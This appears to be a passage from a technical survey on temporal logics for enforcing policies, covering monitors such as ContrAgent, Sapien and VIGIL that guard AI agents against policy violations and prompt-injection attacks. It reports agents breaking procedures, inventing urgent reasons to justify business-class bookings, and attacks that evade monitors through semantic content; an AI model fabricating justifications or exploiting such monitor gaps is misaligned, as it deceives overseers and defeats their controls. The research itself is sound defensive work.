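G ∀p ∀u (approve(u, p) → ¬O request(u, p))

If each payment record names the person who requested the payment, the policy only has to compare that name with the approver's. Anyone counting types of rules in policy files would then classify this one as a comparison between two entities and miss that it came from a temporal requirement.

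### Limits of the two collections

Both collections are small, and neither is a random sample of the policies that organisations use. The Gatekeeper count gives each template equal weight, whether one company uses it or thousands do. Cedar's examples were written partly to show what the language can do, so they may overrepresent the comparisons that Chernov's rules cannot express. Chernov rejected a larger collection of 7,600 Cedar tests because a program had generated them to find bugs, and many of the policies were trivial or deliberately strange.

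Chernov also wrote all the encodings. The Gatekeeper verdicts come from the library itself, so they can reveal a bad encoding, as they did with the exemptions. But they cover only 42 of the library's 180 labelled samples, all for policies that Chernov managed to encode, so they can't test the claim that the other 21 templates don't fit. The Cedar figure of 8 out of 35 is weaker still, because it comes from reading the statements rather than running them.

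The prototype's agreement with Cedar is also less impressive than it first appears. It matched Cedar on 78 of 81 requests (96%), but a program that refused every request would have matched on 71 (88%), because Cedar refuses that many. Of the ten requests that Cedar allows, the prototype allowed seven.

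## What do the policies in AI agent benchmarks need?

An AI agent that acts through software tools needs both kinds of rule found in banking and access control. Some rules judge a single call, such as a limit on the size of a transfer. Others depend on what the agent did or read earlier in the session. Five benchmarks contain a mixture of the two:

| Benchmark | Task | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|
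| SOPBench | Serve customers in seven domains, such as a bank, a hotel and a library | An operating procedure with 1 to 17 constraints per task |
| τ²-bench | Serve simulated customers in retail, air travel and telecoms | A written policy for each domain |
| AgentDojo | Complete 97 short office, travel and banking tasks | The user's request |
| Toolathlon | Complete 108 long tasks with 32 applications and over 600 tools | The user's request |
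| R-Judge | Decide whether an agent behaved unsafely in each of 571 recorded sessions | A list of ten types of risk |

SOPBench measures whether an agent completes the tasks the procedure permits and refrains from those it forbids. τ²-bench's own score depends only on the final state of the database, so an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy along the way. In AgentDojo, some of the text the agent reads comes from outsiders, and the agent fails a case if it serves their goals instead of the user's. Toolathlon has no such cases, so researchers who use it to study safety have to add them.

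AgentDojo and Toolathlon don't supply a written policy. What a guard should allow depends on the request. For example, it should allow one payment when the request is to refund last week's sender, and none when the request is to summarise an inbox.

### Counters outside the automaton

Xiao and colleagues tested their monitor, ContrAgent, on every benchmark in the table except Toolathlon. Its policies consist of contracts. Each contract has a formula for what the agent must guarantee and another for what it may assume about its environment. The atoms come from a fixed vocabulary with two families. Structural predicates test for an event, a text pattern or an exact match, and numeric predicates compare a quantity with a constant. Here are some of them:

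| Predicate | Family | True when | What code outside the formula stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call(T) | Structural | The agent calls tool T | Nothing |
| ArgHas(T, f, p) | Structural | Argument f of the call matches the text pattern p | Nothing |
| Match(f, k) | Structural | Field f equals the value stored under the key k | That value |
| Num(T, f) ≤ c | Numeric | The number in argument f is at most c | Nothing |
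| Cnt(T) ≤ c | Numeric | The agent has called T at most c times | A count |
| Tok ≤ c | Numeric | The session has used at most c tokens | A total |
| Since(a) ≤ c | Numeric | At most c seconds have passed since event a | The time of the event |

When the agent proposes a call, the monitor works in four steps:

1. Code updates the counters as if the call had gone ahead.
2. The same code evaluates every predicate and produces a list of true and false values.
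3. The automaton for each formula takes one step on that list.
4. If the formula has become impossible to satisfy, the monitor blocks the call and undoes the update.

All the arithmetic is over before the automaton moves. The automaton never contains a count, so it stays finite, and because every atom is pointwise, the logic is plain LTLf. (In practice ContrAgent stores the part of the formula that the session must still satisfy instead of building the whole automaton. This saves work, but the monitor may notice a violation later than it could have.)

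The vocabulary limits which rules people can write as much as the logic does. Rule C, which limits refunds to $200 per session, needs the total amount refunded, but the only running total in the published vocabulary is the number of tokens. Adding a predicate Sum(refund, amount) would take a few lines of code and wouldn't change the logic. *Since* adds clock time in the same way, without metric temporal logic, although the paper's formal definitions leave it out.

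Outside code can also store much more than a number. For AgentDojo, ContrAgent restricts calls that have side effects, such as sending a message. If the target of such a call first appeared in a tool's output and the user never named it, it must be one that the task is expected to involve. In first-order temporal logic:

G ∀v ((acts_on(v) ∧ O read(v) ∧ ¬O named(v)) → expected(v))

This rule has the same form as rule D (refunds only to accounts that have paid), and the set of values the agent has read can grow without limit. Code searches the earlier outputs and passes the result to the automaton as a single atom. So ContrAgent's automata use plain LTLf, but the monitor as a whole enforces a quantified rule. Across 22 models, this rule cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. The researchers took the expected targets from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a company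 would not have for a new request.

With this shortcut, checking the contracts against each other can miss conflicts. ContrAgent treats comparisons as propositions and adds facts such as "at most 5 excludes more than 7", much like the earlier side conditions for thresholds. These facts relate two comparisons at the same step, but they don't relate a count to the calls that increase it. Suppose one contract allows at most two transfers and another requires three. With only these facts, the check would find no conflict, because nothing forces *Cnt(transfer) ≤ 2* to become false at the third transfer.

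### How far plain LTLf went

On SOPBench, Xiao and colleagues compared four set-ups with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash and 40 tasks per domain:

| Guard | Success on permitted tasks | Safety on forbidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| The procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model that checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

On a weaker model, safety fell to 45% with instructions alone but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. Two of the paper's three authors, Xiao and Liu, are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent started from that company's open-source software, so they may have a commercial interest in the result.

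In the live test, the agent was safe on 32% of the forbidden tasks without ContrAgent and on 98% with it, so ContrAgent must have prevented about 97% of the violations. The 98% does not mean that LTLf can express 98% of the procedures. When the researchers replayed 5,435 unsafe sessions recorded from 23 models, the same contracts caught 75.1% of them, and only 54.7% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper does not explain why the live figure is so much higher. It attributes the missed sessions to rules that the contracts don't cover. It rules out errors in the most influential atom as the main cause, because making that atom perfectly accurate raised detection only to 75.4%.

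Depending on the model, 74% to 100% of the violations caught concerned a value or a threshold. This is the closest these studies come to counting which rules matter, and it suggests that numerical conditions matter more than ordering. But the paper also says that SOPBench's decisive atoms are structural, such as whether a call returned success. Both can be true if a tool compares the values and the contract only reads the result.

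For τ²-bench, ContrAgent's library contains 37 policy rules that code can check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. ContrAgent leaves out rules that depend on facts in the benchmark's database and doesn't report how many, so the share of the policies that fits plain LTLf is unknown.

Among the 37, models often broke very simple rules. All three τ²-bench policies forbid an agent from messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Checking this rule takes no memory, and its only temporal operator is "always". Claude 3.7 violated it in 97% to 99% of the sessions that τ²-bench counted as successful, so it completed no task correctly four times out of four without a violation. When the researchers ignored this one rule, the share of such tasks rose to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains. In the telecoms domain, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage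 in 46% of its successful sessions. The rule it broke has the same form as rule A (no refund before approval).

### Rules that match an earlier value

Many user requests contain a value that the agent has to look up first. "Pay my Acme invoice" is an example from Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, which describes a policy engine built mainly at Google. A language model reads the request and writes a policy for it before the agent starts. The policy is a regular expression over tool calls, extended with variables. For the invoice it has two steps:

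1. The agent reads the list of invoices, and the engine stores the result in a variable.
2. The agent makes a payment. The vendor must be "Acme", and the amount must pass a short Python test that looks it up in the stored result.

The order of the steps blocks a payment before the agent has read the invoices. The fixed vendor name blocks payments to anyone else, and the Python test blocks an invented amount. If a step can repeat, the variable holds a growing list, so a policy can let the agent forward only an Acme email that it has read, however many emails it reads.

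With variables, the engine may have to keep several interpretations of a session. Suppose the user wants the agent to forward Acme's invoice and answer Bob's question, in either order. Both jobs start with an inbox search. The first search could belong to either job, so the engine stores both possibilities. After the second search, it has two interpretations, each matching the searches to the jobs in a different order. When the agent forwards the invoice, the engine discards the interpretation in which the search for the invoice job didn't return that invoice.

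Regular expressions can also count steps in twos, so this language can express the earlier rule about an audit entry at every second step, which LTLf cannot. None of the paper's example policies uses that extra power. A more ordinary kind of condition is harder to express. In the published grammar, each test sees only one argument of the proposed call. Suppose that last week Alice sent the user $50 and Bob sent $500, and the user asks the agent to refund them both. A payment of $500 to Alice passes a test that the recipient sent money and another that someone sent $500. The correct rule links the two arguments:

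G ∀a ∀m (pay(a, m) → O received(a, m))

Chernov's prototype had the same difficulty with containers and their exemptions.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, use variables to link two steps. They check agents against the documentation of "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions and tools. In one recorded session, an agent processes video from a moving car. It estimates the camera's motion and uses the estimate to find moving objects. The skill's rules require it to validate each intermediate result before using it. The agent validates only the final output, so a formula that accepts any validation could miss the problem. The correct formula names the result:

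G ∀x (use(x) → O validate(x))

VIGIL offers six templates for such rules. In the table, p, q and r are patterns that describe a single event:

| Template | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Absence | p never happens |
| Precedence | p happens only after q |
| Response | q follows every p |
| Bounded response | q follows every p within a set number of events |
| Resolution | By the end, q has happened at or after the last p |
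| Until | After p, r may not happen before q |

Without variables, all six templates fit plain LTLf, since the bound in the fourth counts events, not seconds. A rule becomes quantified when two patterns share a variable. Rules that fit none of the templates use a fallback, which applies "always" to patterns combined with "not", "and", "earlier" and "later". The fallback has no "next" or "until" of its own. Patterns can test text, equality and set membership, but they can't do arithmetic. A numerical limit therefore has to be written as a set of values or a text pattern, and a running total can't be stated directly. Li and colleagues do not report how often they used each template or the fallback.

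A third system, *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), combines both kinds of condition. It translates company manuals into LTL for the order of calls and into solver constraints on strings and whole numbers for their arguments. In its example manual for business travel, an agent must check the distance before it books a trip and may not book flights for trips under 500 km. The system tracks each pair of cities separately. Otherwise, a distance check for Toronto–Chicago would permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal, and one short route would block flights on every route.

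### Facts held in a database

The rules that ContrAgent's τ²-bench library leaves out need information that never appears in a tool call. Kamath and colleagues handle such rules in their own system, Agent-C, which they tested on the earlier τ-bench. Its retail policy says that an agent must "always first confirm the user ID by email or name+zip". Read literally, this is an ordering rule. Kamath and colleagues formalise a stronger version for order details: the agent must have identified a customer, and that customer must own the order. In simplified form:

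G ∀o ∀u ((show(o) ∧ owner(o) = u) → O identified(u))

Agent-C looks up an order's owner in the shop's database through a read-only function that the tool's developer supplies. As in the PayPal case, this look-up is pointwise. If each session serves one customer, the quantifiers are unnecessary, because a monitor can store that customer's ID and compare it with the owner's. ContrAgent's *Match* predicate makes such comparisons. The real requirements are practical: somebody has to write a function for every such fact, and no other process may change the database between the check and the call.

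Agent-C's language has templates for "before", "after", "in sequence", "every call" and "some call", but none that can refer to the very next step. Agent-C translates the templates into first-order logic and uses the solver Z3 to check whether any continuation of the session could still satisfy the policy. If Z3 does not confirm this, Agent-C rejects the call and the model has to try again.

### Judgements of meaning

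The rules these systems miss are mostly about meaning. On R-Judge, ContrAgent's contracts had 97% precision and 87% recall, so they missed about 39 of the 301 unsafe sessions. Xiao and colleagues describe these misses as semantic rather than procedural. On AgentDojo, 82% of the attacks that got past ContrAgent involved no harmful tool call. In the rest, the arguments were legitimate values in themselves, so code could not flag them.

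Tiffany and colleagues found a similar pattern. Of the attack cases that Sapien's policies did not rule out, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on a semantic question that no deterministic test could settle. Most of these cases involved text that the agent produced, such as a message body or file contents.

Sapien and MENTOR use a language model to turn some judgements into propositions. A Sapien policy can include a narrow yes-or-no question for the model, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. A wrong "yes" does limited damage because the rest of the policy still fixes the recipient and the order of steps. MENTOR uses a model to label requests and tool outputs. Its travel manual allows business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and economy is full, and Anand and colleagues report that agents often invent an urgent reason. Kamath and colleagues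 added a tool called *action_confirmed* to τ-bench, which records that the customer has agreed, so the formula can treat consent as an ordinary event. But the agent calls this tool, so the formula can't detect when the agent records a confirmation that the customer never gave.

### Fifteen rules sorted

The table sorts fifteen rules from these papers into the classes used for the other fields. Xiao and colleagues made up the limit on transfers as an example. The other rules come from policies, skills, or the papers' example requests and manuals.

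| Rule | Source | Class | What a monitor stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never send text and call a tool in the same turn | Xiao and colleagues, on τ²-bench | Purely propositional | Nothing |
| Look up data usage before acting | Xiao and colleagues, on τ²-bench | Purely propositional | One bit |
| Confirm the user's ID before any task | Kamath and colleagues, on τ-bench | Purely propositional | One bit |
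| Show an order only after identifying its owner | Kamath and colleagues, on τ-bench | Quantified, or pointwise data if each session has one customer | The customers identified so far |
| Refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card | Kamath and colleagues, on τ-bench | Pointwise data, with a database look-up | Nothing |
| Make at most two transfers | Xiao and colleagues | Stored counters | One number |
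| Pay Acme the amount on its invoice | Tiffany and colleagues | Cross-step comparison | The invoices |
| Forward only an Acme email that the agent has read | Tiffany and colleagues | Quantified | The emails read so far |
| Send Alice a faithful summary of the notes | Tiffany and colleagues | Not formalisable | No stored value is enough |
| Check the distance before booking a trip | Anand and colleagues | Quantified | The routes checked so far |
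| Book no flight for less than 500 km | Anand and colleagues | Quantified and pointwise data | The routes found to be short |
| Book business class only for an urgent reason and if economy is full | Anand and colleagues | Not formalisable until someone defines "urgent" | Depends on the definition |
| Sample the video at six frames per second | Li and colleagues | Pointwise data | Nothing |
| Validate each intermediate result before using it | Li and colleagues | Quantified | The results validated so far |
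| Run Databricks commands only after confirming version 0.292.0 or later | Li and colleagues | Purely propositional and pointwise data | One bit |

Five of the fifteen policies are quantified, a much larger share than among the robot requirements. The sample favours such policies because researchers who build monitors with memory choose examples that need memory. None of the fifteen has a limit in clock time or a sum over a moving window. The banking rules suggest that a company that let agents make payments would probably want both.

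Most of the quantified rules also involve few objects. A trip may have three or four routes, and a support session may involve one or two orders. A monitor can run one copy of the propositional rule for each object, as MENTOR does for routes and the traffic monitors do for vehicles. As with vehicles, the monitor has to recognise an object when it reappears, even though two calls may spell a file name or a city differently.

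### Which comparisons isolate expressiveness?

Several of these papers report that their system outperforms a simpler one, but the systems usually differ in more than their logic. For example, ContrAgent reports 98% on SOPBench with enforcement, against 32% with none.

Sapien's comparison is more informative. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent and asked whether each policy still permits a sequence of tool calls that achieves the attacker's goal. Their baseline is an allowlist of the tools the agent may use for a request.

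| Attack cases ruled out | Allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 cases, range over four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 cases, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 cases, range over four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The gap is larger on Toolathlon because the researchers chose attacker goals there that use the same tools as the user's task, and an allowlist can't block a tool that the task needs.

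The count assumes that every yes-or-no question to a language model gets the answer the attacker wants, so those questions contribute nothing to Sapien's figures. The gain must come from the order of calls, fixed arguments and stored values, but the paper does not test these features separately. Fixed arguments need no memory, since "email only Alice" is a condition on a single call, and a slightly better allowlist could include them. The study has no such allowlist as a baseline, which would have shown how much stored values add. Sapien's policy writer also reviews and corrects its first draft, while the allowlist's writer gets one attempt.

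On Toolathlon, Sapien's policies left 75 of the 212 cases open. In 12 of these, the policy language could have expressed a tighter policy than the model wrote. The other 63 were semantic, so better use of the same language could have raised the result from 64.6% to at most 70.3%.

A Sapien policy can contain a gap that a language model fills in once the agent has read, say, the user's to-do list. This feature mainly helps the agent finish its work. In one AgentDojo task, the to-do list called for an email reply. The task failed under an allowlist because its writer had blocked the email tool as too dangerous. Sapien instead filled the gap with permission to email only the sender. In Toolathlon runs with four models, agents under Sapien completed 43 of 80 tasks, compared with 45 for unguarded agents.

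Kamath and colleagues wrote the same τ-bench policies in the languages of two systems, their own Agent-C and the earlier AgentSpec, whose rules apply when a particular action is proposed. On ordinary retail tasks with the model Qwen3-32B, agents followed the policy in 100% of sessions under Agent-C and 84% under AgentSpec. The 100% follows from Agent-C's design, since it lets a call through only if the solver confirms that the policy can still hold. Agent-C also has database look-ups and can make the model rewrite part of a call. A separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B kept the language fixed and changed only how the model rewrites calls. The model completed 42% of retail tasks within the policy with partial rewriting and 37% when it had to start the call again, and conformance was 100% both times. Some of Agent-C's advantage in completed tasks therefore comes from partial rewriting rather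 than from its logic.

The purest comparison, which is also the most artificial, uses four violations that Xiao and colleagues constructed, in which every call is acceptable on its own. ContrAgent caught all four, and a guard without memory caught none because it judges each call separately. The formula for one of them, "reconfirm before sending after an untrusted read", does not include the read. These examples prove that such violations can exist, but not that they are common.

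VIGIL's evaluation comes closest to isolating expressiveness on real sessions. Li and colleagues gave each system the same policies and the same recorded sessions. For AgentSpec and Progent, which decide about one call at a time, they wrote the nearest rule that the system could express. The fourth system is a language model that reads the whole session. The table shows the share of violations that each one detected:

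| Recorded sessions | VIGIL | AgentSpec | Progent | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 sessions with skills | 95.8% | 47.2% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| 629 from AgentDojo | 99.3% | 96.7% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| 546 from SafeAgentBench, on embodied agents | 94.4% | 93.1% | Not tested | 89.5% |

Memory makes a large difference in the first set but almost none in the other two, because a single call usually reveals the violation there. The benefit of a richer language therefore depends heavily on the choice of sessions. Li and colleagues assembled the first set themselves by searching for sessions that violated an obligation in a skill's documentation, and they kept a violation only if they could identify the events responsible. Such a set can show that temporal rules matter for skills, but not how often agents break them.

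VIGIL raised the fewest false alarms, flagging 8 of the 80 harmless sessions in the first set, compared with 12 for AgentSpec and 47 for Progent. Progent rejects every call that isn't on its list, and much of its poor result reflects that design choice rather than a lack of memory, so AgentSpec is the fairer comparison.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of VIGIL to see what each contributes. Without the code that extracts file names and other values from commands, detection in the first set fell from 95.8% to 63.9%, because VIGIL could neither test a single argument nor match a value across two calls. Without a structured intermediate step in the translation from English, detection fell to 90.3%, partly because the translator then wrote more single-event bans where the policy required an ordering rule. They did not test removing only the temporal templates or only the variables while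 still extracting values, which would have measured the contribution of each directly.

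## What does a richer logic cost when a system is monitored or verified?

A richer logic mainly makes it harder to analyse a policy before deployment. A monitor evaluates a formula on one trace with actual values, which usually takes little computation even when the formula is rich. Checking whether two rules conflict requires searching all possible traces, and for several of the logics above, no algorithm can always finish that search.

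The search determines whether any trace satisfies the formula, a problem called satisfiability. A policy is consistent if some trace satisfies all its rules together. One rule implies another if no trace satisfies the first and violates the second, so checking implication is also a satisfiability problem. Model checking determines whether every trace of a given system satisfies a formula. A system that allows every trace satisfies ¬φ exactly when φ is unsatisfiable, so model checking is at least as hard as satisfiability wherever the modelling language can describe such a system.

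### Plain LTL

For LTL, satisfiability and model checking are both PSPACE-complete, as Bauer and colleagues note. An algorithm can solve either problem with memory that grows only polynomially with the input, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. One reason is that a short formula can require a very long trace. For example, a short formula can use thirty propositions as the binary digits of a counter and require it to go up by 1 at every step, from 0 until all the digits are 1. The shortest trace that satisfies this formula has more than a billion steps. The search still needs little memory because it can discard each step after moving to the next.

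Policies rarely require this kind of counting. *Modal Fragments* (2026) shows that satisfiability drops to NP-complete, as for ordinary propositional logic, if the only temporal operators are "eventually" and "always", or only "next". Most of the motorway rules, for example, use only "always". Comparisons with constants don't change the complexity class, because the translation by Narizzano and colleagues makes a formula at most quadratically longer. LTLf is also PSPACE-complete, and it can be translated into LTL by adding one proposition that marks the end of the trace.

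### How a formula can describe a computer

Formulas with next-value terms, such as x′ = x + 1, are far harder to check. The two-counter machine, a very simple computer, helps explain why. It has finitely many control states and two counters, x and y, that hold non-negative whole numbers. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter that is above 0, or test whether a counter is 0. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that these machines can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts.

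Felli and colleagues show how to write the run of such a machine as a formula. Here is a machine that doubles x and puts the result in y:

- In state 1, if x > 0, subtract 1 from x and go to state 2.
- In state 1, if x = 0, halt.
- In state 2, add 1 to y and go to state 3.
- In state 3, add 1 to y and go to state 1.

With a variable s for the control state, the instructions become:

- t₁: s = 1 ∧ x > 0 ∧ s′ = 2 ∧ x′ = x − 1 ∧ y′ = y
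- t₂: s = 1 ∧ x = 0 ∧ s′ = halt ∧ x′ = x ∧ y′ = y
- t₃: s = 2 ∧ s′ = 3 ∧ x′ = x ∧ y′ = y + 1
- t₄: s = 3 ∧ s′ = 1 ∧ x′ = x ∧ y′ = y + 1

(The appendix to their paper misprints the zero test as a second copy of the subtraction.) If x starts at 1, the run is:

| Step | s | x | y | Instruction that leads to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | t₁ |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | t₃ |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | t₄ |
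| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | t₂ |
| 4 | halt | 0 | 2 | none |

The formula for the whole run fixes the starting values, requires every step to follow an instruction until the machine halts, and requires it to halt:

s = 1 ∧ x = 1 ∧ y = 0 ∧ G(s = halt ∨ t₁ ∨ t₂ ∨ t₃ ∨ t₄) ∧ F(s = halt)

Some finite trace satisfies this formula exactly when the machine halts. The same construction works for every two-counter machine, so an algorithm for satisfiability would also decide whether a given machine halts. No algorithm can do that for all two-counter machines, so satisfiability is undecidable.

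The damage comes from combining a zero test, addition and "always". A zero test alone is a harmless comparison with a constant, and an addition that links a fixed number of steps is an ordinary arithmetic problem. But "always" applies the addition at every step, so the formula can carry a number of any size along a trace of any length, and the zero test lets later steps depend on its exact value.

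### Restrictions that restore decidability

Geatti, Gianola and colleagues (2023), in *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)*, identify five classes of formulas for which satisfiability is decidable, provided that the underlying arithmetic is:

| Restriction | Example | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| No next-value terms | G(amount ≤ 50) | Values at different steps are unrelated |
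| Only "eventually" and "next", with "not" only before atoms | F(x′ = x + 1 ∧ X(x = 5)) | The formula links a fixed number of steps |
| Bounded lookback | F(x′ > 2y) ∧ G(x + y > 0) | Chains of dependent values have a maximum length |
| Conditions that repeat along the trace only compare rational numbers, without adding them | G(x′ ≥ x) ∧ F(x = 2) | Only the order of the values matters |
| Conditions that repeat along the trace only compare remainders of integers, or integers with constants | G(x′ ≡ x + 1 mod 2) | There are finitely many remainders |

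Several earlier requirements fit. "No refund larger than the one before it" only compares values. The audit rule, which requires an entry at every second step, originally used x′ = x + 1, but it depends only on the parity of x, so the remainder version works just as well. Felli and colleagues also cite a published specification for a magnetometer on a NASA drone, in which every atom is a plain comparison.

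All five classes satisfy a more general condition that Geatti and colleagues call finite memory. Their procedure builds a trace step by step and summarises what the conditions so far imply about the current values. In one of their examples, x starts below 0 and never rises, y starts at 1 and rises at every step, and the two must eventually be equal. A naive search would extend the trace forever, but the summary after every step is the same, x < 0 and y > 1, and so is the remaining task. A longer trace therefore can't help, so the procedure stops and reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. A formula has finite memory if it can produce only finitely many different summaries, which guarantees that the procedure stops.

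Rule C (at most $200 per session) fits none of the five classes, because the total depends on every earlier refund. But if amounts can't be negative, the $200 limit gives the rule finite memory. With rule B capping each refund at $50, the total lies between $0 and $50 after one refund. The upper bound then rises to $100, $150 and $200, where it stops. The search also ends when checking the claim that four refunds under rule B can never exceed $200. An atom's form can therefore suggest that the search might not end, even when the full rule ensures that it does.

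Outside these cases, a solver working over finite traces can still look for a satisfying trace of length 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. It will eventually find one if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. *LeanLTL* (2025) notes that, more generally, LTL modulo theories has a full decision procedure only for some theories, and even then realistic problems can be intractable.

### Deadlines, stored values and quantifiers

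Exact time bounds can make a logic as hard to verify as counters do. In continuous time, any number of events fit into an hour, so an hour of trace can represent a computer memory of any size. A formula that uses "exactly one hour later" can require the next hour to repeat that memory with one small change, which simulates one instruction. Satisfiability for full MTL is therefore undecidable over infinite traces in continuous time. In *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality* (1996), Alur, Feder and Henzinger showed that satisfiability becomes EXPSPACE-complete if no interval in the formula is a single point, which means the memory needed may grow exponentially with the formula's length. "Approval at most 24 hours before the refund" meets this condition because its interval spans 24 hours.

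Satisfiability and model checking for MTL also become easier if the whole trace must end within a fixed time. *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (Ho, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2019) shows that both problems are then EXPSPACE-complete, even with exact deadlines. The results for MTL largely carry over to STL, because a proposition can replace each comparison between a signal and a constant.

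Storing just one data value can make formulas very hard to analyze, even without arithmetic. *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata* (Demri and Lazić, 2009) studies formulas that store a value and later test whether another value equals it. With one stored value and only future operators, satisfiability over finite traces is decidable, but the worst-case running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Adding a second stored value, adding a past operator or switching to infinite traces makes it undecidable. Banking policy P3 must store both the customer and the transfer number until the bank reports the transfer, so it falls outside the decidable case.

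Konur reports a stronger negative result for first-order temporal logic. Even with only two variables and one-argument predicates, no program can list all the valid formulas, so no proof system can prove every true implication between policies. The difficulty arises when a temporal operator applies to a formula with two free variables, because the formula can then track two objects at once. The monodic fragment prevents this by allowing at most one free variable under each temporal operator.

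If monodic formulas also have at most two variables in total, satisfiability on finite traces is EXPSPACE-complete, as Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2022), in *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*, prove. It drops to NEXPTIME (exponential time for an algorithm that can guess) if the input also gives a maximum number of steps. Rule D (refunds only to accounts that have paid) fits this fragment with a single variable:

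∀a ((¬refund_to(a) U paid(a)) ∨ G ¬refund_to(a))

Segregation of duties does not fit, because ¬O request(u, p) has free variables for both the person and the payment. An engineer could treat each pair of person and payment as one object, but only if no other rule mentions the person or the payment separately. The τ-bench rule about showing an order only after identifying its owner has a different problem. It can be written with one variable:

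G ∀o (show(o) → O identified(owner(o)))

But *owner* is a function from orders to customers. Konur notes that over infinite traces, once the logic has even one function symbol, no algorithm can list all the valid formulas, even when formulas are limited to one variable.

### Why a monitor has less to do

A monitor doesn't have to search for values, because the trace supplies them. Suppose account 17 pays, and the agent then issues refunds to accounts 17 and 23. Only two accounts occur in this trace, so rule D unfolds as it would for a fixed list of accounts:

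G(refund_to₁₇ → O paid₁₇) ∧ G(refund_to₂₃ → O paid₂₃)

The second half is false at the refund to account 23. Evaluating a plain LTL formula takes time roughly proportional to the length of the formula times that of the trace.

Unfolding a formula with many nested quantifiers can take a lot of computation. If the trace contains 1,000 values, one quantifier produces 1,000 copies of the formula inside it, and three nested quantifiers produce a billion. This is why Bauer and colleagues find that evaluating a first-order formula on a finite trace is PSPACE-complete when the formula is part of the input. But a company fixes its policy in advance, and for any fixed formula the number of copies grows only polynomially with the size of the trace. A monitor can often skip most of these copies by looking up only the values in the current event.

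Pointwise atoms take even less computation to check. Checking whether given numbers solve a polynomial equation takes only a few additions and multiplications, even though no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a whole-number solution.

### Where monitoring becomes hard

Memory is one limit, because a monitor for Rule D has to store a growing set of accounts. Time bounds can also make memory use grow. Ho and colleagues note that in continuous time, no monitor for full MTL can work with fixed memory, because it might have to remember the times of arbitrarily many events. The usual remedy is to assume a maximum event rate. If an agent makes at most ten calls per second, a one-hour window contains at most 36,000 timestamps.

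A monitor's size also depends on its design. Bauer and colleagues compared two monitors on random traces of 100 events. One rewrites the formula after each event to record what the rest of the trace must satisfy, and the other uses automata. For one formula, the rewriting monitor kept growing because it added redundant copies of the same obligation, while the automaton-based monitor stayed roughly the same size.

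For some formulas, no monitor can ever give a verdict. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, use the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which has the same form as the earlier rule about confirmation messages. No violation is ever certain, and a later request could overturn any report of success. They also give a simple test for MTL formulas written with "not", "and" and "until". A monitor can detect every violation if each "until" without a time bound is inside an odd number of negations. It can detect every success if the number is always even. The example becomes:

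¬(true U (request ∧ ¬(true U grant)))

The outer "until" is inside one negation and the inner one is inside two, so the formula fails both tests. Requiring grants to arrive within five time units makes the formula more complicated, but it also bounds the inner "until", which then no longer counts in the tests. A monitor can therefore detect every violation.

A monitor may also need to detect that a violation has become inevitable. Suppose the shop adds a rule that the agent must pay every refund it promises. The agent has paid out $180 and now promises another $30. It hasn't broken any rule yet, so a monitor that only checks whether a rule has been broken would allow the promise. But paying the $30 would violate rule C, and not paying it would violate the new rule.

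Detecting such cases in general is as hard as satisfiability. To test whether a formula φ is satisfiable, we give the monitor one arbitrary step and the formula X φ. After that step, a violation is inevitable exactly when no trace satisfies φ. Detecting inevitable violations is therefore PSPACE-complete for LTL, and the earlier undecidability results for first-order LTL and cross-step arithmetic come from versions of this argument.

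For some formulas, reaching a verdict early is harder than deciding satisfiability. Felli and colleagues consider conditions on integers of the form "x exceeds y by at least k". Satisfiability is decidable for formulas built from these conditions. But a full monitor must also recognise when success has become certain, so it has to reason about the negated formula. The negated conditions include "x′ is less than 2 above x" and "x is below x′", where x′ is the next value of x. Together these mean x′ = x + 1, which again lets formulas express counters and makes full monitoring undecidable.

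Practical monitors give weaker guarantees. The first-order monitor of Bauer and colleagues never gives a wrong verdict but may miss one that is already certain. The monitor of Ho and colleagues reports a violation only when the trace so far contains all the evidence for it. In the refund example, an engineer can also replace the reasoning about the future with a stricter rule, that the money paid plus the money promised must stay within $200, which can be checked with an ordinary stored counter.

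Rules A to D don't need early verdicts. A step without a refund never violates any of them, so an agent that has complied so far can always keep complying by issuing no more refunds. A monitor that checks the rules at each proposed refund blocks every violation before it happens.

### The refund rules in context

The next table lists the worst cases for each logic. The monitoring column covers verdicts reached before a trace ends, since formulas in every listed logic can be evaluated on a finished trace. A "finite-state" system has finitely many states, each with fixed data.

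| Logic | Satisfiability | Model checking | Monitoring with early verdicts | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | Bauer and colleagues |
| LTLf | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete if every run ends | PSPACE-complete | De Giacomo and Vardi; translation to LTL |
| MTL, continuous time | Undecidable over infinite traces; EXPSPACE-complete within a fixed time limit | Same as satisfiability | Undecidable over infinite traces | Ho and colleagues for the time limit |
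| MTL without exact deadlines | EXPSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete | Decidable | Alur and colleagues |
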